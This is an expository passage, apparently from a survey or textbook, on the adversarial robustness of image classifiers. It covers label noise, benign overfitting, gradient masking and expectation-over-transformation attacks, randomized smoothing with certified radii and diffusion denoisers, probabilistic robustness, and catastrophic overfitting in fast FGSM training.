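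Human labelling errors harm robustness much less than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with about 9% wrong labels. The network that fitted human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same rate of random errors made a network clearly more vulnerable. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby, so each wrong label puts fewer test images at risk. Mislabelling is also not the only cause of adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats used a data set with no wrong labels and trained on each image only once, and their ordinary network was still easy to fool.

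### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied it in linear regression with more weights than examples, where many sets of weights fit the data exactly. They analysed the set with the smallest L2 norm. They proved that, if the noise in the targets is not too small, this model's ordinary error goes to zero as the data set grows, while its error under an attack of fixed L2 size grows without limit. This happens even when the true function is robust. They proved a similar result for two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training.

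A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and a much smaller variance $v$ in each of $d$ others. The true function depends only on the first direction, and each of the $N$ targets contains random noise with standard deviation $s$.

If $d$ is much larger than $N$, the weak parts of any two training inputs are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $dv$. The model can therefore reproduce the noise $e$ in one target by adding $e/(dv)$ times the weak part of that input to its weights, which hardly affects the other examples. Doing this for every example gives weights $w$ in the weak directions with

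$$\|w\|_2^2 \approx \frac{N s^2}{d v}.$$

On a new input, these weights add an average squared error of $v\|w\|_2^2 \approx N s^2/d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large. But an attacker who can change the input by up to $\epsilon$ in L2 norm can move the output by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and $\|w\|_2$ grows as $v$ shrinks. With 1,000 examples, a million weak directions, $s = 0.1$ and $v = 10^{-7}$, the memorised noise changes a typical prediction by about 0.003. But $w$ has length 10, so an attack of size 0.1 can change the prediction by 1. If the targets contain no noise, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly are never longer than the true weights, so the model remains robust.

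Fresh input noise has the opposite effect on the same model. It acts as a penalty on squared weights, which multiplies the weak weights by $dv/(dv + N\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this cuts the length of $w$ from 10 to 0.1, while the weight on the strong direction keeps 99% of its value. The model then no longer fits the noise in the targets. The penalty does little harm here because the weak directions carry no signal. But Hao and Zhang prove that no strength of this penalty can keep both the ordinary error and the error under attack small if the variances and the true weights do not fall off too quickly from one direction to the next and the signal is not too weak relative to the noise.

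## Keeping the noise at test time

A network can keep adding noise after training, so it gives slightly different scores each time it classifies the same image. Some designers hoped this randomness would confuse attackers. Others have the network classify many noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer, and they can prove that no change to the image below a certain size alters that answer.

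### Randomness as an obstacle to attack

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-Ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) adds noise layers to a network and combines its outputs over several runs. Parametric noise injection, from the same year, adds noise to the weights or the hidden values and learns the noise level during training.

When a network keeps its noise at test time, its input gradient changes from run to run. Suppose the average slope has the same size $g$ at every pixel, and individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of $10g$. A single draw then has the right sign at only 54% of the pixels. FGSM moves the other 46% in the direction that lowers the loss, so most of the changes cancel, and the loss rises by only about 8% as much as it would with the correct signs. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes an attack look weak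 by hiding or scrambling the gradients it uses, while the adversarial examples still exist.

A fair test averages the gradient over $k$ noise draws before each step:

$$\frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta,\, x + \delta + \xi_j,\, y).$$

In the same example, averaging the gradient over 100 draws gives the right sign at 84% of the pixels and raises the loss by 68% of the full amount. With 1,000 draws, the attack is practically at full strength. This method is called "expectation over transformation" because the attacker maximises the average loss over the random part of the defence. PGD already does a little averaging because it computes a fresh gradient at every step, but usually not enough.

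Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on hidden or scrambled gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Two of the broken defences were random. One switched off hidden units at random, and the other randomly resized and padded the image. Neither kept any accuracy against attacks that averaged over the randomness, which shows that withstanding an ordinary attack is weak evidence that a random defence is robust. The tests did not include random self-ensembles or parametric noise injection, so they don't show how much of those methods' reported gains would survive such attacks.

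Attacks that use no gradients are a useful second check. If such an attack does better than PGD, the network's gradients are probably misleading. Preble and colleagues' noisy networks kept more accuracy under one such attack, the Square attack, than under AutoPGD, so this warning sign is absent. But noise interferes with the Square attack too. The attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, and an unlucky noise draw can make a useless change seem to raise it. Preble and colleagues also found that combining noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on the inputs and shaped noise in the second layer protected better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks. An attack that averages over both kinds of noise would show how much of this gain is real.

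Randomness can even help the attacker. If the noise makes a network misclassify an image one time in ten, an attacker who submits that image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error.

### Adding noise to a finished adversarial example

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, cite Athalye and colleagues and describe adversarial training as the only approach that still works. They train a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and noisy images, and at test time they add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to each adversarial image before the network classifies it. They argue that the noise disrupts the attacker's carefully calculated change to the image.

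None of the reported attacks takes this noise into account. The attacker calculates a change to the input using the network without noise, and the noise is added afterwards. The results therefore don't show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

The reported gain also has several possible causes. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 47.05% for a network trained on PGD examples to 65.41% for the full method. But Dang and colleagues also added noisy images to the training set and changed the learning rate schedule. With the original schedule, the noisy version reached 55.95%, so about half of the improvement came with the new schedule. They did not separately test noise in training and noise at test time.

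For a linear classifier with equal weights, an FGSM change with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the limit they used, moves the score about 17 times as far as typical noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, so noise added afterwards can hardly undo it. DeepFool looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary and stops as soon as it has crossed, so noise can easily undo its changes. If the boundary is flat, noise returns about half of these images to the correct side. An attacker who expected the noise would move the images further past the boundary.

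The results fit this explanation. Accuracy was 83% under DeepFool and 81% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also looks for a minimal change. Both figures are higher than the network's 78.65% accuracy on clean images, which an attack with no effect would have left unchanged. Either these attacks were not working against the noisy network, or Dang and colleagues measured the figures on different images.

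### A vote with a guarantee

A smoothed classifier turns the randomness into a fixed answer. If $F(x)$ is the base network's class for the input $x$, the result of the vote is

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[F(x + \xi) = c\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the base network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", then $G(x)$ is "cat". A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies labeled "cat" can't change much.

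Lecuyer and colleagues used this fact to build the first ImageNet classifier with a robustness guarantee. They adapted their proof from differential privacy, the theory behind private training, by treating an image's pixels as the data. Li and colleagues (2018) then proved a larger radius using information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius provable from the class probabilities alone.

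Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any $\delta$ with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This is the certified radius. For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, the top class gets 90% of the votes, and one other class gets the remaining 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. If the remaining votes are spread out and the runner-up gets only 2%, the radius is 0.83.

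The theorem assumes nothing about the base network, which can have any architecture and can even be random. Other methods for proving robustness had to track a change in the input through the network layer by layer, or limit how sharply the output could change with the input, and in 2019 none of them worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof looks for the base network that would lose the most votes. Start with two classes, and suppose we know only that the correct class gets a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The attacker moves the image by $\delta$. Points on the far side, in the direction of $\delta$, become more likely to appear as noisy copies, and points on the near side become less likely. At a point $z$, the probability density changes by the factor

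$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The correct class loses the most votes if all its points are where the factor is smallest, on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

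Once the boundary is flat, the share of the correct class after the change is easy to calculate:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The correct class's share of the votes stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a change of length 0.5 leaves the correct class with at least 61% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 leaves it with at least 50%. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to the correct class's lowest possible share and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

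For two classes, this is again the half-space formula $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate under noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10% errors, the formula gives 0.64. The isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.64 of an error of the base network, and the smoothing theorem implies that a change to the clean image must have length at least 0.64 to alter the vote.

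These statements are compatible because they describe different attackers. An attacker on the base network can choose the best change for a particular noisy copy, while an attacker on the vote has to choose one change for all the copies before the classifier draws the noise. A change that makes the network misclassify one copy usually doesn't make it misclassify the others. The noise must therefore be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could tailor the change to them.

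### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so anyone who removes the noise and uses the base network directly loses it. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of 27.7, so almost no noisy copy of an image lands within a distance of 1 from the original. The base network could therefore misclassify the clean image and every point within that distance, while the vote is still correct and has a large certified radius.

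For a linear classifier with two classes, the vote gives the same answers as the base classifier, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. So smoothing doesn't help a linear classifier whose boundary lies too close to the data. It can help a neural network whose boundary has thin spikes or small pockets near the image, because few of the noisy copies fall inside them, so they have little effect on the vote.

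The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true one. Suppose inputs lie on a line, $\sigma = 1$, and the base classifier is wrong only between $-0.52$ and $0.52$. At $x = 0$, about 60% of the noisy copies are classified correctly, which certifies a radius of 0.25. Moving away from $x = 0$ puts fewer copies into the bad interval, so the majority vote is right everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues construct such examples with a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

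### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is below one half, abstain. Otherwise certify the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{limit})$, which assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single class.

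The procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of certifying a radius within which the vote could change. With so many samples, the confidence limit reduces the radius only slightly. If the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, it is about 0.56.

Certifying a large radius takes far more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for $p_A$ is 0.99993, and the radius can't exceed $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a radius of $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same class. The practical way to certify larger changes is therefore to use stronger noise.

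Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card of the time. Predicting without certifying is faster, because finding the class predicted most often takes fewer noisy copies than measuring its lead. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%, because no class was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%, so it would have got most of the images it had abstained on wrong.

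An attacker can also exploit abstentions. A change slightly smaller than the true radius can make the top two classes almost tie. The correct class still wins the full vote, but a small sample is not enough to identify it with confidence, so the classifier abstains. If abstaining is itself harmful, for example because it stops a machine, the certified radius overstates the protection.

### Why the base network has to train on noise

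The theorem holds for any base network, but it is useless if the network can't recognise noisy images. Adding noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves it about 194 from the original in L2 distance. If a network has trained only on clean photographs, its votes on such noisy images may be close to guesswork. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore trained the base network with Gaussian noise, as did Cohen and colleagues, who used the same $\sigma$ in training and in the vote.

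Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, justify this kind of training with Jensen's inequality. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Then

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[p_y(x+\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[-\log p_y(x+\xi)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss in noise training, and the left-hand side is the loss of a classifier that averages its probabilities over the noise, which is close to taking a vote. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the averaged classifier's loss, though this bound can be far above the actual loss. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on half the noisy copies of an input and 0.01 on the rest, the average training loss is 2.3, but the loss of the averaged probability is only 0.69.

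In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) proved that, for problems with two classes, training on noise can't be expected to help without further assumptions about the data. They also described distributions for which it does help.

A small example shows how noise training can do harm. Suppose 90% of the inputs lie at 0 and belong to class A, 10% lie at 0.5 and belong to class B, and $\sigma = 1$. A classifier trained on clean inputs can put its boundary at 0.25, and the vote then classifies both points correctly with a certified radius of 0.25. A classifier trained on noisy inputs learns which class is likelier for each noisy value. Because the noise mixes the two classes and A is nine times as common, this classifier predicts A for every value below 4.64, and the vote then misclassifies every B input. Noise training works well on photographs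 as long as the noise is weak enough that a noisy image of one class rarely looks like an image of another.

### How much accuracy smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images with a 50-layer base network. The table gives the best noise level for each radius. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

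| L2 radius | $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper's main text gives $\sigma = 0.50$ for a radius of 2.0. This must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level, and the detailed results in the appendix match the table here.

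A change of length 1 can turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These radii are therefore small compared with changes a person would overlook in a large photograph.

Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. On CIFAR-10, the vote classified 83% of clean images correctly at $\sigma = 0.12$, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 61% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 41% with $\sigma = 1.0$. The user has to choose one noise level in advance and accept lower accuracy even when nobody attacks.

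Later work kept the theorem and improved the base network. Salman and colleagues (2019) trained it on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. Other methods reward a large certified radius directly during training, or penalise votes that differ between nearby inputs.

### Denoisers in front of the classifier

Training a large network on noise takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each noise level. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead, and taking the vote over the outputs of the two combined. Gu and Rigazio's denoisers had made new attacks easier in 2014, but this doesn't threaten the guarantee when a vote is used, because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single base network and covers every possible attack on it within the radius.

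Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they have learned to estimate the noise in an image at every strength. Carlini and colleagues selected the step whose noise level matched $\sigma$ and removed all the estimated noise $\hat\xi$ at once. The classifier then receives

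$$(x + \xi) - \hat\xi = x + (\xi - \hat\xi).$$

Many small steps would take longer and could let errors accumulate. Using ready-made models without further training, they reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues three years earlier. Much of the difference comes from better networks, since the diffusion model and the classifier were both far larger than the earlier base network.

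Hedayatnia and colleagues point out that the leftover error $\xi - \hat\xi$ grows with $\sigma$, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. A denoiser may remove a dog's ear along with the noise, or add a new one. Retraining the classifier on denoised images helps, but random noise seldom produces the worst mistakes. To find them, their method draws a random noise vector, moves it one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, adds it to an image, denoises that image and trains the classifier on the result.

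Their comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how certified accuracy at four radii has developed since 2019. The figures for the diffusion denoisers come from 500 test images and a common 110-layer classifier.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training against the vote (2019) | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ready-made classifier (2022) | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
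| Diffusion denoiser, classifier retrained on denoised images (2022) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier retrained on the worst denoised images (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The 2019 method of Salman and colleagues still gives the best results up to a radius of 0.5, and denoisers overtake it only at larger radii, where the noise has to be stronger. The pattern is the same on MNIST. At a radius of 0.5, the best method without a denoiser certified 98.2% of the digits and the 2025 method at most 94.6%. At 1.25, the 2025 method was ahead, with 92.0% against 88.3%.

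On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, both with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 1.0$, they certify 40% at a radius of 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. Accuracy on clean images was 79% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 68% with $\sigma = 1.0$. They describe the results as a new state of the art, but they certified only 100 images. When they reran the earlier method with a retrained classifier, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 68%, so the improvement amounts to six images. Their 74% is also only three points above the 71% that Carlini and colleagues had published for a different classifier. The sample is probably small because each image needs 10,000 noisy copies, so certifying 100 images takes a million runs of a diffusion model with 552 million weights.

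The denoising can also involve several random steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested such methods on 250 ImageNet images at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. Denoising each noisy copy five times and taking the majority class, instead of denoising it once, raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. The gain comes from easy images, where the vote over noisy copies was already correct and only the certified radius improves. If a single denoising gives the right class 90% of the time and the five runs fail independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. Under the two-class formula, this raises the certified radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $2.38\sigma$.

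### Changes measured in L-infinity

Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball in L2 distance, whereas many attacks limit the change to each pixel. A change of up to $\epsilon$ in every coordinate can have an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so an L2 radius $R$ guarantees only an L-infinity radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.012 in every coordinate, or about 3 brightness steps out of 255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a step in every coordinate, which is smaller than an ordinary image file can store.

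A common limit for attacks is a change of 8/255 to each pixel value, or $\epsilon = 0.031$. Covering all such changes would take an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the larger photographs. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 12.2 needs a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Higher resolution compensates for part of this. If an image grows from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, each old pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore withstand noise four times as strong, as Cohen and colleagues note, and the L2 radius can grow by the same factor. But the L2 length of a given change per pixel also grows by a factor of four, so the L-infinity radius doesn't change.

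Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise can't certify more than the L2 ball if one knows only the class probabilities. They suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes one extension that uses stronger noise in some directions than in others and certifies a region of matching shape. But in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a wide class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every coordinate.

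## Combining random noise with adversarial training

Adversarial training lacks the guarantee that smoothing provides, but in practice it better resists attacks that change every pixel, and the trained network runs at normal speed. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images, and PGD multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly the number of attack steps. Researchers have tried to reduce both problems by bringing random noise back into training.

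### From a random direction to the worst one

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, compared random changes with chosen ones inside the same training method. The method penalises any change in the network's class probabilities when the image moves by $r$. It measures that change, $D(r)$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. Since $D$ has its minimum at $r = 0$, its slope there is zero, and for small $r$

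$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst $r$ of length $\epsilon$ points along the direction in which $D$ curves most. If one direction has nearly all the curvature, the worst change raises $D$ about $n$ times as much as the average random change of the same length. This is the familiar factor of $\sqrt{n}$, squared because $D$ grows with the square of the change.

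The method finds the worst direction approximately, in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along $d$ and compute the gradient of $D$ there, which is proportional to $Hd$.
3. Rescale that gradient to length $\epsilon$ and use it as $r$.

The random draw is necessary because the gradient of $D$ is zero at the clean image, so it gives no direction. One step is often enough. On MNIST, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.036 along the worst direction. If the curvature is 100 in the worst direction and 1 in all the others, multiplying by $H$ raises that component to 3.6 while the rest keeps a length of about 1, so the result points close to the worst direction. Miyato and colleagues call this virtual adversarial training because it compares the network's outputs with each other and requires no correct label. As a control,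 they skipped the gradient and used a random direction.

| Training on MNIST | Errors on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| Random changes | 0.843% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit | 0.788% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.637% |

Random changes removed about 27 of the 111 errors in 10,000 images, and virtual adversarial changes removed about 47. Miyato and colleagues tuned the size of the changes for each method on held-out images, searching lengths from 5 to 15 for random changes and from 1 to 3 for virtual adversarial ones, so random changes helped less even when they were several times as long. They did not attack the networks, so the table shows only that chosen directions improve generalisation more than random ones. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a longer paper on the method, also found that random changes reduce test error less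 than virtual adversarial ones.

### Raising an exponent

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) connected the average loss of noise training with the worst-case loss of adversarial training through a single exponent $q$, in an objective that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) describe in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

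Here $\delta$ is a random change within the attacker's limit. With $q = 1$, this is noise training. A larger $q$ gives larger losses more weight, and as $q$ goes to infinity, the expression approaches the largest loss, ignoring losses that occur with probability zero.

Suppose the loss is 0.01 on most changes but 5 on one in a thousand. The inner expression is 0.015 for $q = 1$, 0.16 for $q = 2$, 2.5 for $q = 10$ and 4.7 for $q = 100$. So even a moderate exponent gives a rare error a large influence on training.

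The training program has to find the rare error before it can weight it. A hundred random changes would miss this one about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.01 whatever $q$ is. Rice and colleagues therefore used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move towards the changes that contribute most to the estimate. Robey and colleagues argue that evaluating the objective accurately during training still takes too much computation, and that it is unclear what a given $q$ means for the finished network. In their own CIFAR-10 test, a network trained this way correctly classified 85.1% of clean images but only 3.2% of images attacked using PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

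### Tolerating a small share of errors

Robey and colleagues replace the exponent with a fraction $\rho$, which is easier to interpret. They count an image as an error only if the network misclassifies more than a fraction $\rho$ of its randomly changed copies. For a general loss, they ignore the fraction $\rho$ of changes with the highest loss and minimise the largest loss among the rest.

This quantity is a quantile, which is hard to minimise directly. They minimise an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share $\rho$:

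$$\min_\alpha\; \Big[\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta \max\big(0,\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \alpha\big)\Big].$$

Financial analysts call this formula "conditional value at risk" and use it to measure the average loss in the worst cases. The training program draws several random changes for each image, adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and updates the weights using only those losses. With $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary noise training, and as $\rho$ shrinks it approaches training on the worst case. In the example above, with $\rho = 0.01$, the quantile is 0.01, which misses the rare error, while the average over the worst 1% is 0.51.

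Robey and colleagues proved that a classifier can resist all but a fraction $\rho$ of the allowed changes with little loss of clean accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension, for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but not for $\rho = 0$. This is again because random changes rarely point in a harmful direction. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the changes inside an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$ move a linear score less than a change of size $0.04\epsilon$ aimed straight at the boundary. Resisting 99% of the ball is therefore about as hard as resisting an attacker with 4% of the original limit.

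Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same thing. They used random changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, and PGD with the same limit.

| Training | Clean images | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Right under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Worst share of the noise | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| PGD examples | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

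Training on the worst share of the noise made the network much more reliable under noise and barely hurt its performance on clean images, but gave no protection against PGD. This is unsurprising given the half-space formula. Noise of this size has a standard deviation of 0.018 per coordinate, so 99% of the noisy copies stay on the image's side of a flat boundary only 0.042 away, while PGD can move the image by up to 1.74. Ordinary noise training didn't even improve the result under noise, probably because the noise was so weak.

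On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, training on the worst share of the noise gave some protection. Accuracy under PGD was 26%, compared with 5% after noise training and 94% after PGD training. Robey and colleagues also report that a smaller $\rho$ raises accuracy under attack and lowers it on clean images. But reaching the worst case this way would require finding it among random draws, and gradient-based search can find it with far less computation.

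Resistance to 99% of random changes may be the right goal for a designer who is worried about accidents rather than attackers. Whether a network meets it depends on the distribution of random changes the designer expects. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate of the risk when that distribution is unknown.

### How one-step training collapses

The other use of noise is to save computation. FGSM training needs one extra gradient per update, while PGD training may need seven or ten. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports training an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 8/255$, starting each attack from the clean image. The network correctly classified 85% of clean images but 0.00% of images attacked by PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

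The network had been robust earlier in training. Stopping before it lost that robustness preserved an accuracy of 38.9% under the same attack, though accuracy on clean images was then only 71%. Wong and colleagues named the sudden loss of robustness "catastrophic overfitting".

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a sudden loss of robustness during training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also compares the input gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass.

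FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the gradient at the starting point. After the collapse, the loss along that direction can rise to a sharp peak and fall again before the end of the FGSM step. FGSM then jumps over the peak and lands on a harmless image, but PGD's smaller steps can find the peak. Training on the harmless image does not remove the peak. The network has in effect learned gradient masking, although nobody designed it as a defence.

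Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies random pixel noise. When they set this filter to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify individual filters responsible in deep networks, but the small network suggests that noise might help because a network that amplifies pixel noise also has gradients that change from one point to the next.

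### A random start, and the case against it

Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse by moving the image at random before taking the FGSM step. Their change to the image is

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each coordinate of the random start $\eta$ is drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps each coordinate of the perturbed image within $\epsilon$ of the clean image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 44.01% with $\alpha = 8/255$ and 46.06% with $\alpha = 10/255$, the latter after 12 minutes of training on one graphics card. Seven-step PGD training with the same shortcuts reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. On ImageNet, training with the random start gave 43.43% accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and 30.18% at $4/255$.

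A network trained against FGSM may appear robust only because of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which gradient masking does not affect because the solver checks every possible change to an image. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it confirmed that 96.8% of the images were robust for one-step training with a random start and 96.7% for PGD training.

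They suggested that the random start works because it gives the network more varied examples. Plain FGSM training includes no changes smaller than $\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by changing every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in PGD training too. Accuracy under PGD attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so this kind of variety isn't needed.

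Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the change. Clipping cuts off part of many steps, and some steps partly cancel the random move. The root-mean-square L2 length of the result is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

For $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 10/255$, this is the length of a plain FGSM step that changes every pixel by about 7/255. FGSM is more accurate with a shorter step because the loss is more nearly linear close to the image. So they tried plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full step without noise.

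The formula also fits a failure that Wong and colleagues had reported. At $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ the average length is the same as for plain FGSM, and training with that step size ended at 0.00%. They also got 42.37% by starting from the change computed for the previous batch of images instead of from fresh noise, which points the same way.

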